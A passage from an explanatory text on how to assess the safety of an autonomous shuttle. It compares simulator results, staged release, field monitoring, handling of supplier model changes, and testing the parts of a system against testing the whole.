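A simulation of the whole system lets engineers repeat dangerous situations thousands of times and change one condition at a time. It cannot reveal an effect that its designers left out, and its results may not carry over to another simulator. Gao and colleagues tested the same driving models in three simulators built from recordings of real streets:

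| Driver | Turns passed in AlpaSim | Turns passed in Odyssey | Turns passed in HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| Replay of the human driver | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The simulators contain different turns, which may explain part of the variation. But models passed an average of 64% of turns in a simulator that their developers had trained them in or reported results on, compared with 36% in the other two. An assessor should therefore include a simulator that the developers have not used.

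Simulated traffic can also cause false failures. In *Lao Siji*, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so a vehicle that would have braked in reality could rear-end a car that had stopped correctly and then pulled away late.

Trials with real equipment include effects that a simulation may omit, such as worn brakes, vibration and delays in the computer. The shuttle company could use a closed track and a dummy pedestrian. But these trials are slow and rarely include unusual combinations by chance. In the earlier example, a shared cause such as wet snow disabled both the detector and the radar brake in one encounter in 20,000. A trial of 300 randomly chosen encounters would have a 1.5% chance of including one. People on a test track also know they are in a trial, so they may behave more predictably than patients outside a hospital.

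The National Academies observe that safety considerations are not always apparent until a system operates in the real world. The company can limit the harm from problems that appear this late by releasing the system in stages. It might begin with one slow shuttle that has an attendant on board, then remove the attendant, and later raise the speed and add more vehicles. At each stage it needs a stated reason to continue and a way to return to the previous stage.

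A successful early stage is limited evidence about the next one. One shuttle meets about 830 people in its lane each month, so by the rule of three, a month without a missed person shows only that the miss rate is probably below 1 in 280. The stage with one shuttle cannot show the oscillation between two roads, and a summer trial does not test the shuttle in snow. The attendant also changes the system, since passengers may stay seated because they are being watched.

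Monitoring covers the conditions and scale of actual use, but it finds a problem only after the problem has begun, and only if the problem leaves a noticeable sign. If the detector misses someone who then steps aside, the shuttle's records may show nothing unusual. The company could look for such cases by comparing the detector's output with radar data or by having people review a random sample of video.

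Automatic monitors make errors too. A shuttle might use a trained model to decide whether fog has become too thick for it to operate. The National Academies warn that such a check is subject to the error rate of the model it uses. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the detector might also cause the fog monitor to make an error.

Changes at a supplier need particular attention. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications that depended on language models that suppliers later withdrew. Four in five moves to a replacement came after the old model had stopped answering, and the failures were often quiet. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where possible, running a set of test cases after every update, and watching for unusual changes in service. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a tool for detecting changed behaviour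 does not determine how to respond, so these precautions work only if someone can act on a warning. For the shuttle, a named manager should have the authority to restore the old version or stop the service.

DNV therefore describes assurance as a continuous process instead of a single assessment before release. This suits a system that changes often, but the company would still need enough evidence before the first journey to justify the risk to pedestrians.

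### Why assessors still need the parts

A test of the whole system can show that something is wrong without showing why. Two of the models that Gao and colleagues tested both scored 0.46 overall on HUGSIM, but one passed 51% of turns and the other 68%. The researchers had to separate turns from the rest of the journey to see this difference. They then had to alter the car's heading and position separately to find out what made the turns fail. After the Tempe crash, investigators similarly examined the driving system, the operator and the company one at a time.

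Dividing a system for assessment becomes harder when developers replace separate parts with one large model. Codevilla and colleagues call the separate evaluation of perception, mapping and control extremely fruitful, but note that it does not apply to a model that turns images directly into steering commands. An assessor can still examine the cameras, the controller and the brakes around such a model, and can test it on particular manoeuvres. But the assessor would have no separate detector result to show whether the model turned too late because it failed to see the kerb or because it planned badly.

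Testing parts separately is also faster. Wang and colleagues note that evaluating a single driving model in a common simulator can take hours, while testing it on recorded data is far faster. *Optimas* (2025) uses this advantage to improve systems with several AI components. It trains a separate measure for each component to reflect the performance of the whole system, so that developers can improve components without running the whole system each time. Its developers acknowledge that components that are good individually may still work poorly together. The shuttle's engineers could use recorded images to reject weak detectors and reserve simulation and track time for the best two or three.

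Analysing the parts shows which combinations are worth testing. Twelve components form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and few companies could test them all in every kind of weather. The control diagram shows which components exchange commands, and a comparison of assurance contracts shows which ones depend on the same condition. For the shuttle, that comparison shows that the detector and the radar brake both need clean covers. Engineers can then put wet snow on both sensors at a test track and see in an afternoon whether the shuttle stops. If they relied on random encounters instead, they would need about 60,000 of them, or six years of service, for a 95% chance of meeting the shared failure once.
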